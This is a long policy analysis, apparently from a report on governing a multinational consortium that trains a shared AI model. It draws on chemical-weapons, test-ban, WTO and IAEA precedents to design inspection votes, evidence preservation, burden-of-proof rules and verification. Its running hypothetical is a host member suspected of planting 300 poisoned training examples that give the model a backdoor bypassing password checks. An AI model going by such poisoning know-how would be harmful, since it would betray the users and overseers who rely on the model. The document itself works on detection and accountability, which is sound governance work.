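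Cuba requested the first in 1997, accusing the United States of spreading thrips, tiny insects that damage crops. A few months before the outbreak came to light in December 1996, a Cuban airline pilot had reported a US aircraft releasing a substance over the island. The United States said its pilot had released smoke to signal his position. It produced the flight manifest and the aircraft's specifications to show that the tanks Cuba suspected would have been full of fuel.

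Eighty-one member states attended the meeting in August 1997. Of those that later submitted their views, only North Korea concluded that the United States had broken the convention. The officials in charge reported that they could not reach a definitive conclusion, citing the technical complexity of the subject and "the passage of time". Cuba took the matter no further. Chalmers and Wingo suspect that the complaint was at least partly a political gesture, but the outcome would have been just as unsatisfactory for a sincere accuser.

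In 2022 Russia called the second meeting, alleging that the US Defense Department was funding prohibited work in Ukrainian laboratories. It submitted 23 working papers and 184 pages of scanned documents, some of them partly illegible. Ukraine and the United States addressed every area of concern, though not every question. The 89 member states present reached no consensus, and Russia asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so Russia's would have failed even if no member had a veto.

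Inspectors might have helped the accused states as much as the accusers, because neither meeting cleared anyone. But they might not have ended the argument. According to the United States, Russia and its supporters were already circulating a statement before the 2022 meeting began, saying that Russia's questions remained unresolved.

### Five members, one ally

The Security Council vote also shows why it matters how abstentions count. The ten abstentions had the same effect as votes against. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, blocking the investigation would have required votes from three quarters of the Council's 15 members, or 12. Only three voted against, so the investigation would have gone ahead. Some of the abstainers would surely have voted differently if abstaining had meant starting an inquiry, but many governments would rather not take sides in a quarrel between powerful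 states.

In a consortium of five, a single vote can decide whether an inspection goes ahead. Suppose A wants B inspected, C always votes with B, and D and E are neutral. If the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members vote to block it, blocking takes four votes, because three quarters of five is 3.75. If it instead needs approval from 59% of the members, the proportion in the test-ban treaty, approval takes three votes, because 59% of five is just under three. The result then depends on whether A and B can vote and, if they can't, on whether the number of votes required falls too.

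| Rule | Who votes | Votes needed | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs unless blocked | All five members | 4 to block | D and E must both join B and C to stop it |
| Runs unless blocked | C, D and E, with the threshold unchanged | 4 to block | Nobody can stop it |
| Runs unless blocked | C, D and E, with the threshold at three quarters of three | 3 to block | D and E must both join C to stop it |
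| Waits for approval | All five members | 3 to approve | D and E must both join A |
| Waits for approval | C, D and E, with the threshold unchanged | 3 to approve | C can veto it |
| Waits for approval | C, D and E, with the threshold at a majority of three | 2 to approve | D and E must both approve |

If D supports the inspection and E abstains, the inspection goes ahead under all three versions of the first rule and fails under all three versions of the second.

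In a small group, barring the two parties from voting can make an inspection impossible to block, even though the rule seems fair. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes both parties but still requires three quarters of all members, including those two, to block a request. That works on its 41-seat Executive Council, where 31 of the other 39 members can still block a request if both parties hold seats. If five states copied the same wording, blocking a request would take four votes, but only three states could vote.

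The test-ban treaty is less clear about the parties' votes. It allows them to join the Council's deliberations "without voting", but the US analysis of Article IV explains this as a way to hear from states without a seat on the Council. It is uncertain whether a state with a seat loses its vote. All five members of a small consortium would probably sit on its council, so their agreement would have to specify whether the parties can vote.

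Letting inspections proceed unless members block them also gives a lot of power to an accuser with an ally. If C is A's ally instead of B's, no version of that rule allows B, D and E to stop the inspection, even if the request is baseless. A consortium could instead let an inquiry proceed unless two of the three members outside the dispute object. The two neutral members could then stop a baseless request even if the third was A's ally, and an ally of B could not stop a serious request on its own. Combined with something like the WTO's test of sufficient evidence, this rule seems to suit five members better than either treaty's voting rule.

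### What an inquiry costs an innocent host

The main argument for a low threshold is that evidence disappears. Some test-ban negotiators wanted the Council to wait for a formal report on the accused state's explanation before voting. The US analysis objects that this delay could have prevented inspectors from detecting the shorter-lived traces of an explosion. Access logs can disappear too. If B's system deletes them after six months and A notices the problem in the fifth month, the best evidence of who uploaded the 300 examples could be deleted during a few weeks of argument about whether to investigate.

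But inspections expose secrets. According to the same analysis, some states feared that test-ban inspectors would be too intrusive, and that others might abuse inspections to gather information. The treaty therefore requires inspectors to begin with the least intrusive methods, and it lets the inspected state protect confidential information unrelated to the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a similar protection. In B's data centre, the machines that trained the shared model might also hold government or commercial work. The logs would show who has access to what and how B's security operates, which would help anyone planning sabotage.

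An inquiry can also stop a rival's work. If a training run took 100 days and cost $6.6 billion, the Oxford memo's projected figure, each day that inspectors halted it would cost roughly $66 million. A member with a competing national model might want that delay regardless of what the inspectors found. The penalties both treaties provide for abusive requests may discourage this, but they are imposed only after the work has been delayed.

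A more immediate protection is to limit what the inquiry may do. In A's case, the panel could ask for one night's logs and the training data loaded that night, while training continued. If those files contained unrelated secrets, B could offer another way to answer the question. If the panel then wanted the full dataset or access to the machines, it would need a separate vote, just as test-ban inspectors do before they can drill.

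Keeping the request private would further reduce the harm it does. Under the Anti-Dumping Agreement, authorities must avoid publicising an application until they decide to investigate, although they notify the exporting country's government before starting. Britain told the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2003 that it had resolved some of its doubts about their declarations through informal, confidential contacts. Member A made its accusation public at the outset, which made it harder for B to admit a mistake and for A to accept an innocent explanation.

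### Preserving evidence before inspecting it

Most of these objections have much less force against an order to preserve evidence. B would suspend automatic deletion and copy its logs, data, code and checkpoints, but nobody else would read them yet. B's secrets would stay secret and training would continue, so the main expense would be storage. B could delete the copies if it turned out to be innocent, but logs that expired before anyone copied them could not be recovered.

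A rough calculation shows how far apart the two thresholds could be. Let *p* be the probability of tampering, *L* the loss if the evidence needed to deal with it is unavailable, and *c* the cost of a step that would secure that evidence. The step is worth taking if

*p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*.

Suppose *L* is 100, preserving the records costs 1 and inspecting them costs 20. Preservation is then justified at any probability above 1%, and inspection only above 20%. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores the chance that preserved records will never be opened, but the two thresholds remain far apart as long as storing files costs much less than exposing them.

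Chemical weapons inspectors recently did something similar in Syria. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW (2026), reports that its staff planned to visit a location with undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. In 2025 they and the Syrian authorities postponed the visit because nobody could guarantee the team's safety. The OPCW advised Syria to safeguard the items in place until inspectors could come, and the visit went ahead after Syria supplied the security information in January 2026. The new Syrian authorities were cooperating, however, and asking a state to guard evidence against itself is much riskier.

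A consortium can reduce that risk because files, unlike chemical munitions, are easy to copy. The hashes that B sends out during training cannot restore a deleted file, so B could also deposit encrypted copies in another member's territory. Dividing the key among the five members would prevent any one of them from reading the copies alone. The number of key pieces needed to open the copies should match the voting rule. Otherwise B and C could lose the vote and still block the inquiry by withholding their pieces.

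Making the copies routinely would be better still, because no one would have to accuse anyone to get them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would take up two petabytes. Saving the internal state of the training algorithm as well could multiply that several times, but the storage would still cost very little compared with the training run. The members could then reserve preservation orders for things harder to copy in advance, such as staff messages or the contents of a particular machine's memory.

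If A does need such an order, it should get it before asking B for an explanation, because the request would have to describe what A had found, and a guilty engineer who heard about it would know which files to delete.

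## Does the accuser have to prove the case, and what if the accused holds the records?

When a tampering case reaches a hearing, Member A may have little more than its tests on grid requests, while Member B has the access logs. WTO judges have dealt with versions of this problem since the 1990s. Under their basic rule, the accuser must prove its case, but an accused state loses if it has no good reply to a reasonable case.

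### Whoever asserts a fact must prove it

The rule comes from a trade dispute between India and the United States. In 1995 the United States restricted imports of woven wool shirts and blouses from India under a textile agreement that allowed temporary limits when imports threatened domestic producers. India argued that such limits were an exception to normal trade rules, so the United States had to justify them.

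The Appellate Body, which then heard WTO appeals, disagreed in *United States* (1997), known as *US – Wool Shirts and Blouses*. It held that whoever asserts a fact, accuser or accused, must prove it. The judges could not see how any court could work if "the mere assertion of a claim might amount to proof". They also held that if one side's evidence raises a presumption that its claim is true, the burden shifts to the other side, which fails unless it rebuts the presumption.

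India won anyway, because it had produced enough evidence to raise the presumption and the United States could not rebut it. *Burden of Proof and the Prima Facie Case* (Kim, 2007) explains that the burden lets judges decide a case they would otherwise have to declare undecidable. *Burden of Proof in Environmental Disputes in the WTO* (Horn and Mavroidis, 2009) gives an example from a European complaint about a 1916 American law. The panel said that if the evidence on how to interpret the law remained evenly balanced, it would choose the interpretation that favoured the United States, the accused.

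### When the accused has to answer

A prima facie case is evidence strong enough to raise the presumption. If the accused does not effectively refute it, a WTO panel has to rule for the accuser, as the Appellate Body explained in *EC – Hormones* (1998), a dispute over a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones.

The panel in that dispute had put the burden on the Europeans because their ban departed from international food standards. Kim thinks it did so out of fairness, since it is hard for an accuser to prove that another country's health measure breaks the rules. The Appellate Body reversed the panel on this point. It said that departing from a standard did not justify a special burden of proof, and that such a burden could amount to a penalty. It also said the panel should have asked, for each rule, whether the United States and Canada had presented enough evidence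 of a breach before requiring the Europeans to disprove one. The Europeans still lost because they had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment.

Taking each rule in turn would limit what Member A's tests could achieve. Good results would require Member B to explain why the model behaves abnormally, but not to answer for its intelligence service.

The Appellate Body has never said exactly how much evidence makes a prima facie case, because it thinks the amount varies from one dispute to another. In a later case about online gambling, it set a minimum, which Kim quotes. The accuser must identify the measure it objects to and what that measure does, name the obligation at stake, and explain why the two conflict. A's announcement that B's staff had planted a backdoor would fail this test, because it did not say what they had changed or how the change had caused the missing password checks.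 B's silence would not make up for the gap. Horn and Mavroidis describe a dispute in which Mexico offered no defence to some of the American claims about its soft-drink taxes, and the panel still checked whether the United States had made its case.

An accused state that introduces facts of its own has to prove them. Japan restricted imports of American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial plant disease. The United States argued that ripe apples without symptoms did not spread it. Japan replied that infected apples might be shipped through a sorting mistake or an illegal act and could then spread the disease. In *Japan – Apples* (2003), the WTO's Appellate Body held that Japan had to prove this, rather than the United States having to disprove it. Japan complained that the burden had shifted to it too early, but the Appellate Body answered that it had not shifted at all, because Japan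 had been responsible for proving its own assertions from the start. Japan lost because the panel accepted that bacteria in infected apples could survive the journey, but not that they were likely to infect plants in Japan.

Similarly, if B claims that an outsider stole the password, it should have to offer some evidence, such as a login from an unfamiliar address. But B would not need evidence to point out that twelve engineers shared the account and that A has not ruled out eleven of them, because B would be identifying a weakness in A's case rather than alleging a new fact.

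The apples ruling also cites an earlier decision that a panel may not use its own experts' evidence to rule for an accuser that has not made its own case. A consortium would be unwise to copy this rule, because a forensic panel may be the only body that sees B's records. The founding agreement should let A rely on whatever the panel finds.

### What exactly shifts?

When the Appellate Body says that the burden shifts to the accused, it might mean the burden of production or the burden of persuasion. In the shirts case, India thought the panel had given both sides a burden of proof, while the United States thought the panel had only required India to bring evidence forward and had not assigned the burden of persuasion to anyone. The Appellate Body upheld the panel without saying which reading was right.

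In an essay quoted at length in the blog post *Barcelo on Burdens*, the law professor John Barceló calls the terminology "disturbingly ambiguous." He describes two mistakes a panel could make. It might demand overwhelming evidence before accepting that the accuser has a prima facie case, because the consequences for the accused look serious. Or it might accept a weak case and then require the accused to prove its innocence. Either mistake could happen in the panel's private discussions and never appear in its published decision.

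Suppose the standard is the balance of probabilities, and A's evidence alone makes it 60% likely that B's staff planted the examples. B's reply brings the figure down to 50%. B wins if the burden of persuasion stayed with A, but loses on the same evidence if the panel believes the burden moved to B. A panel that required a 90% likelihood before asking B for anything would have dismissed the case without hearing B's reply.

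Barceló would abandon the language of prima facie cases, presumptions and shifting burdens. The accuser would bear the burden of persuasion on its claim throughout, and the accused would bear it on any defence.

The ambiguity may do less harm at the WTO than he fears. Horn and Mavroidis point out that the judges look at all the evidence together, and that a panel need not announce whether there is a prima facie case before it considers the defence. But a consortium's judges would come from several legal traditions and have no earlier cases to guide them. Their founding agreement could state that A always bears the burden of persuasion, and separately specify when B must produce its records.

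### Who can produce the evidence most cheaply?

Economists who study litigation often argue that the side able to produce a piece of evidence at lower cost should have to produce it. Horn and Mavroidis consider a related criterion, private information (facts that only one side knows), in discussing a dispute over sardines. Peru objected to European rules that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, contrary to an international standard. It said it could not be expected to know why the Europeans considered the standard unsuitable. The panel agreed and put the burden on the Europeans. The Appellate Body put it back on Peru, which could request an explanation under the treaty's transparency rules and learn more during the case.

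Horn and Mavroidis think the Appellate Body was wrong to put the burden of proof on Peru. If the burden fell on whichever side held the private information, the Europeans would have had to produce the evidence. Peru won anyway, so bearing the burden did it no harm, but a right to ask for an explanation is much less useful to an accuser who suspects that the other side will lie.

A made-up example shows how the costs might add up in a consortium. Suppose it costs A $2 million to reconstruct a night's uploads from outside, and B $100,000 to retrieve and check the logs. Ten suspicions arise over the life of the project. If A has to reconstruct events each time, the bill is $20 million. If B has to retrieve its logs each time anyone complains, it is $1 million. But if A must first run a $20,000 test, and only two of the ten suspicions survive it, the bill is

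10 × $20,000 + 2 × $100,000 = $400,000.

The least burdensome of the three arrangements makes the accuser do a modest amount of work before the accused has to open its records. A prima facie requirement can work this way, but only if the accuser can obtain the required evidence. The definition in *EC – Hormones* may require too much, since the accuser must present enough evidence to win if the accused says nothing.

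But the host that can retrieve the logs at the lowest cost can also forge them most easily. The hashes it sends out during training would expose a later change only if they covered the logs.

Wrong decisions also do harm. Horn (2011), in *The Burden of Proof in Trade Disputes and the Environment*, uses an economic model to study how the burden affects judges' errors, and suggests that a rule that benefits the environment may not benefit global welfare. In a consortium, similarly, a rule that catches more tamperers may also condemn more innocent hosts, and after one or two wrongful findings nobody may want to host.

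### When the accused keeps the records back

WTO panels can ask a government for information but cannot search its offices. Member governments have agreed that they should answer panels' requests promptly and fully. In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising exports of regional jets. The panel asked for details of how a Canadian export agency had financed one sale, and Canada refused to supply them, arguing, among other things, that it did not have to answer until Brazil had made a prima facie case.

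The Appellate Body rejected that argument. A panel may need the information to decide whether there is a prima facie case, so it can ask at any stage, and members have a duty to respond. If they refuse, the panel may draw an adverse inference. The original panel had chosen not to, and the Appellate Body said it might well have drawn the inference itself, but it let the panel's decision stand, so Brazil lost on that sale.

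The United States did better against Turkey in 2007. Turkish importers needed a certificate from the agriculture ministry to bring in rice, and the United States said the ministry had been refusing certificates for rice imported at the ordinary tariff. It had a handful of rejection letters, internal recommendations to suspend approvals, and papers from Turkish court cases. It also had a letter from a Turkish minister promising that approvals would begin in April 2006, which suggested they had stopped before then.

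Turkey replied that it had approved 2,242 certificates, about 95% of the applications. It provided summaries but said that its criminal law prevented it from handing over copies, even with confidential details blacked out. It eventually offered 56 applications that it had first rejected and later approved, on condition that the panel did not show them to the United States. The panel refused, because WTO rules forbid private communications between a panel and one side. It found that the United States had already established a prima facie case with its documents, drew "appropriate" inferences from Turkey's refusal to provide copies, and ruled against Turkey.

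Turkey had little to gain from either choice, since the documents might well have confirmed the accusation. But the inference only completed a case that the United States had built from other sources, and panels seldom draw such inferences even when they can. Member A should not expect to win just because B refuses to cooperate.

Anti-dumping investigators have a more routine remedy when an exporter refuses to answer their questions or significantly obstructs the investigation. They may decide on the "facts available", which often means using figures from the domestic companies that complained. Under the Anti-Dumping Agreement, an exporter that withholds information can get a worse result than if it had cooperated. The agreement also says investigators should treat second-hand information with special caution and, where practicable, check it against independent sources. If an exporter has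 done its best, investigators cannot ignore its information merely because it is imperfect.

A panel that draws an adverse inference treats a party's silence as evidence of what the missing documents contain. Under the facts-available rule, the panel instead replaces the missing documents with evidence from other sources. If B withheld its logs, a forensic panel could use building-entry records, data that the seconded engineers had sent home, or A's reconstruction of the night. These sources might show who was in the data centre, and might also clear B, without anyone having to guess why B was silent.

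The ICJ allowed inferences from one side's control of the evidence in the 1949 Corfu Channel case, decades before the WTO was founded. The case arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships.

### Proving that something never happened

Some facts are hard for an accuser to prove even if nobody is hiding anything. Suppose B admits that its engineers added the 300 examples, but says the consortium's steering committee approved them as part of a security exercise. A would then need to prove that the committee never approved them.

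The ICJ faced a similar difficulty in *Diallo* (2010). Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman, had lived in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo for 32 years when the authorities detained him in 1995 and then expelled him. Guinea said they had not given him the procedural protections he was entitled to. The Court said the usual rule, that whoever alleges a fact must prove it, was not absolute. It reasoned that an accuser cannot generally be expected to prove that officials failed to follow a procedure, because if they did follow it, their government can usually produce documents to show it.

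The Court stopped short of reversing the burden of proof. It said that a missing document does not always mean that officials skipped a step, because they do not record every step in writing and time may have passed. It also expected both sides to help establish the facts. Congo claimed to have told Diallo orally that he could ask for consular help, but offered no evidence, and the Court ruled against it. Guinea's claim that officials had mistreated him in detention also failed for lack of evidence. The reason for relaxing the rule did not apply to that claim, because it alleged an act rather than an omission.

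On this reasoning, B should have to produce the committee's approval. A committee that authorises changes to a shared model would normally keep minutes, and B's engineers would have needed the approval before they acted. But *Diallo* would not help A prove that B's intelligence service had ordered the change, because A would be alleging something B did, and B could not document the absence of an order.

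The wording of the founding agreement might also matter. If it prohibits "unauthorised changes", B can argue that A must prove the lack of approval as part of its accusation. If it prohibits all changes "except those the committee has approved", A can argue that approval is a defence, which B must prove. WTO judges require the accused to prove genuine defences, but they said in *EC – Hormones* that calling a provision an exception does not make it one. Kim complains that they have never set a clear test, and Grando (2006), in *Allocating the Burden of Proof in WTO Disputes*, describes their decisions as "in a confused state", with artificial distinctions between similar provisions. Consortium members could avoid this argument by stating in the agreement that anyone who relies on the committee's approval must prove it.

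### Three rules and a failed disk

The consortium could make the accuser prove everything without the accused's records. It could require the accused to produce the records or face an adverse inference, while leaving the burden of persuasion with the accuser. Or it could shift the burden of persuasion to the accused once the accuser shows something suspicious.

Suppose A's own evidence leaves the question evenly balanced. The examples came from the shared account at B's data centre, but either B's staff or somebody else might have produced them. The logs would probably have settled it, but they were lost when a disk failed. The disk failure was an accident, though the judges may not be able to tell.

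| Rule | B can show that the disk failed | Nobody can show why the logs are gone |
|---|---|---|
| A proves everything | A loses | A loses |
| B produces the records or faces an inference | A loses | B probably loses |
| B bears the burden of persuasion | B loses | B loses |

Requiring the accuser to prove everything protects an innocent accused host, but it also protects a guilty one that wiped the disk. A host that had tampered would therefore have a strong reason to delete its logs.

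Putting the burden of persuasion on B removes that temptation, but it makes an innocent host lose because of a broken disk, even after proving that the disk broke. It also gives other people a reason to destroy the logs. Three of the engineers who used the account came from Members C and D. If one of them had planted the examples, wiping the disk would shift the blame to B. A high standard of proof would make this worse. If B had to show that it was 75% likely to be innocent, it would lose whenever the probability of its guilt was above 25%.

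Requiring B to produce the records or face an inference is the only one of the three rules under which the reason for the loss matters. How much it should matter depends on how often logs disappear anyway:

odds of guilt after the loss = odds before × P(logs missing | guilty) / P(logs missing | innocent).

Before the logs are lost, the probability of guilt is 50%. If a guilty host's logs would go missing 50% of the time and an innocent host's only 5% of the time, the ratio is 10 and the probability of guilt rises to 91%. If innocent hosts lose their logs 25% of the time, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises only to 67%. If B proves that the disk failed by itself, and that the failure was equally likely whether B was guilty or innocent, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. A then loses because it still has the burden of persuasion.

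These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the true rates for AI data centres. The members could still learn something useful by recording how often B's systems lost data before any accusation.

This rule seems the best of the three for a consortium, but B might be innocent and still unable to prove why a disk failed. Keeping copies of the logs in another member's territory would protect B better than any rule about inferences. The duty to produce records should also begin before A has a complete prima facie case, as in *Canada – Aircraft*, since A may need B's logs to complete it. The inference should cover only what the missing records could have shown. Missing access logs could support an inference about who loaded the 300 examples, but not about who gave the order.

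## Can a member be required to show that it did not tamper?

Under the WTO's rule, Member B wins if the judges cannot tell what happened. The IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear programmes, known as safeguards, can have the opposite result. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all its nuclear material and let inspectors check the declaration. If the inspectors cannot confirm that the material is still in peaceful use, that can count against the state, even without proof that it diverted any.

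### When not knowing is enough

The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which diplomats call INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 19, if the Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states, finds that the Agency "is not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, it may report the state to the UN Security Council. The Board must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board. A state can take most disputes about its agreement to arbitration, but not a finding under paragraph 19.

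According to Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, the drafters wanted this power because they thought inspectors were unlikely ever to prove diversion, and a Board that had to wait for proof might never be able to act. They also wanted to protect states from being reported over trivial problems. Carlson says the Board needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not before it concludes that a state diverted material, and he does not think ignorance alone is enough. But a state that refuses to cooperate commits a serious breach by refusing, so the Board can find it in non-compliance without deciding whether it diverted anything.

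Paragraph 19 therefore doesn't quite reverse the burden of proof, because the Board finds only that the Agency can't tell whether the state is guilty. The equivalent in a consortium would be a finding that the forensic panel could not confirm that the agreed training had produced the model. That would be a good reason to stop using the model, although many people would hear it as a verdict against B.

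### Balancing the books

Safeguards can put this demand on states partly because nuclear material is a physical substance. A plant's operators record what comes in and goes out, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should have 1,050 kg left. If inspectors measure 1,046 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for. That difference is within measurement error if the measurements could be wrong by 6 kg in total, but it needs explaining if they are accurate to 1 kg. INFCIRC/153 requires the Agency to state these limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for.

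UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, describes how the IAEA handles a discrepancy. The state first gets a chance to explain it. Inspectors then refer it to the Agency's Director General if it involves a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb (8 kg for plutonium).

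None of this requires an accusation. States agree in advance to routine inspections, and INFCIRC/153 limits how much time they can take. For a plant that processes plutonium, the usual maximum is 30 × √*E* person-days a year, where *E* is the amount of material, measured in a standard unit. A plant with 400 units can expect up to 600 person-days, and the maximum doubles for a plant with four times as much material. Because every such plant gets these visits, a visit doesn't suggest that anyone suspects the operator.

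However, the books can balance while a state keeps a second stock that it never declared. In 1995 the Board reaffirmed that inspectors should check declarations for both "correctness and completeness" (IAEA, 2013). Completeness is much harder to check. Many states have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Heinonen notes that none of the eight states whose violations had reached the Board had a protocol in force at the time.

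### May a state refuse a special inspection?

If routine inspections leave questions open, the Agency can seek a special inspection. Paragraph 73 allows this if the Agency considers the state's information, including its explanations, inadequate to do its job, even without evidence of a particular breach. But paragraph 77 requires the Agency to consult the state, and provides for extra access "in agreement with the State". Disagreements go to the Board or to arbitrators. If the Board decides that action is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to act without waiting for the arbitrators.

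Commentators disagree about whether the state may still refuse. Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?*, a 2013 blog post, argues that it may, because access depends on the state's agreement and to "call upon" a state is to urge it, not to order it. On this reading, a refusal breaks no rule and gives the Board no grounds for a finding of non-compliance. The post criticises three analysts who wanted the Agency to demand a special inspection in Syria because they thought this would make its request legally binding. Carlson, whose view is closer to theirs, counts refusing a special inspection, or ignoring an "essential and urgent" demand, as non-cooperation serious enough for a finding of non-compliance.

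The post makes a reasonable case about paragraph 77 but underestimates paragraph 19. Even a lawful refusal can leave the Agency unable to verify that nothing is missing, and the Board may report that. The post avoids this result by claiming that the Agency is responsible only for declared material, so a refusal at an undeclared site leaves no relevant gap. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Board's position on completeness. Carlson also points out that paragraph 19 refers to all material "required to be safeguarded", which includes material a state has hidden.

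A consortium could avoid the argument by stating in its founding agreement that the host must admit the panel once the members have approved an inspection, and that refusing is itself a breach.

### North Korea and Syria

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all of it in 1990. Plutonium changes composition at a known rate as it ages, and the inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had also separated plutonium at other times. The United States supplied satellite photographs of two sites that seemed to hold waste from this work. In February 1993 the Agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme.

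The Board declared access essential and urgent. North Korea responded in March by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and found that the Agency could not verify that no diversion had occurred. The Board did not have to decide how much plutonium North Korea was hiding. The samples contradicted North Korea's declaration, so the non-compliance finding had a firmer basis than the refusal of access alone. But the Agency still did not get access to the two sites, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

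In Syria the Agency drew a conclusion about what the state had done. Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building in the same place. It allowed inspectors one visit, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said that the building had been a non-nuclear military facility and that the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the Agency thought unlikely. Syria then refused further access to the site.

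In May 2011 the Director General reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The following month the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. The Agency had never formally demanded a special inspection, so the Board did not have to settle whether Syria could have refused one.

A state that fails to declare nuclear material or activities can still avoid a finding of non-compliance. The Board expressed serious concern about such failures by South Korea and Egypt but did not find either state non-compliant. Carlson explains that there is initially a presumption that a failure to declare may be part of a plan to divert material, and the state then has to satisfy the Agency that it was not. Poor training or a weak national regulator can be an acceptable explanation. In a consortium, B might similarly admit that its staff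 had loaded an undeclared dataset, and then show who had approved it and what it contained.

### Iran, before and after the bombing

The Board made both kinds of finding in its resolution on Iran of 12 June 2025, which passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance and, in a separate paragraph, that the Agency was not able to verify that there had been no diversion.

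The grounds included physical evidence as well as missing paperwork. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at undeclared sites, and Iran had given no technically credible explanation for them. The Director General had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and related activities at three locations. The Agency also could not account for some uranium from metal-production experiments in 1995–2000. It could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with its declared stock or still had it outside safeguards. The Board also accused Iran of cleaning up sites and giving inaccurate explanations, but it postponed a report to the Security Council.

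Iran maintained that it had declared everything it was required to, and suggested that sabotage might explain the contamination. Member B could similarly say that it had disclosed everything required, and that sabotage might explain the 300 poisoned examples in its training data.

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, when inspectors had planned to visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared only on 12 June. The United States soon joined the bombing. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential Agency report from November 2026. The Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran has since allowed visits to some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power plant, but not to the bombed ones.

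In June 2026 the Board repeated its paragraph 19 finding by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. It noted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that the Agency had by then been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium for about a year. On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". Iran, Russia and China jointly argued that the referral had no legal basis. Iran's president said his country would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

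The Council is unlikely to act. Eight days after the Board's vote, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor sanctions on Iran, as Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports.

In November, the two sides were still arguing over who was to blame. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", citing the Director General's view that no technical obstacle now prevented access. Najafi replied that holding Iran responsible for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

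The bombing explains why inspectors had to stop work in June 2025, and fear of further attacks may explain some of Iran's reluctance since. But it can't explain the earlier failures on which the Board based its original finding, and it isn't an obvious reason for Iran to withhold updated reports on its nuclear material.

A finding under paragraph 19 doesn't depend on whose fault the uncertainty is. In a booklet on safeguards, the IAEA applies the paragraph to any inability to verify that arises from "technical or other circumstances". A consortium should consider the cause. Otherwise member A's hackers could wipe member B's logs, and A could then demand that B clear up the resulting uncertainty.

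Paragraph 76(d) of INFCIRC/153 is a better model for such cases. If a state decides that unusual circumstances require longer limits on access, it and the Agency must promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their work. According to Carlson, nobody had used this provision by 2022. Under a similar rule, B could make up for lost logs by helping the panel rerun the disputed part of the training. If B rejected every substitute, the members would have better reason to blame it than they had from the loss alone.

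### Iraq and the missing bombs

Iraq shows what can go wrong when a state has to account for things it no longer has. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and surrender them for destruction under international supervision. Iraq hid part of its stock, then destroyed much of it in the summer of 1991 without telling inspectors and kept few records. It did not admit to having made biological weapons until 1995. By November 2002, when the Council demanded a full and accurate declaration in Resolution 1441, Iraq had little proof that it had destroyed the weapons and a long record of lying about them.

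The declaration ran to about 12,000 pages and left many old questions unanswered. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological weapons inspectors, gave the Council an example in January 2003. Iraq had said that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document recorded only 13,000. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The inspectors knew of the discrepancy only from the two documents and had not seen the bombs themselves.

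Blix described the bombs as unaccounted for. In February he warned the Council not to assume that missing weapons existed, though he did not rule it out. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, argued that the burden was on Iraq to disarm, not on the inspectors to find what it had concealed. The inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

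The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles either. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It also learned that Iraqi scientists had dumped some of the missing anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces, and had kept this from inspectors because they feared how he would react.

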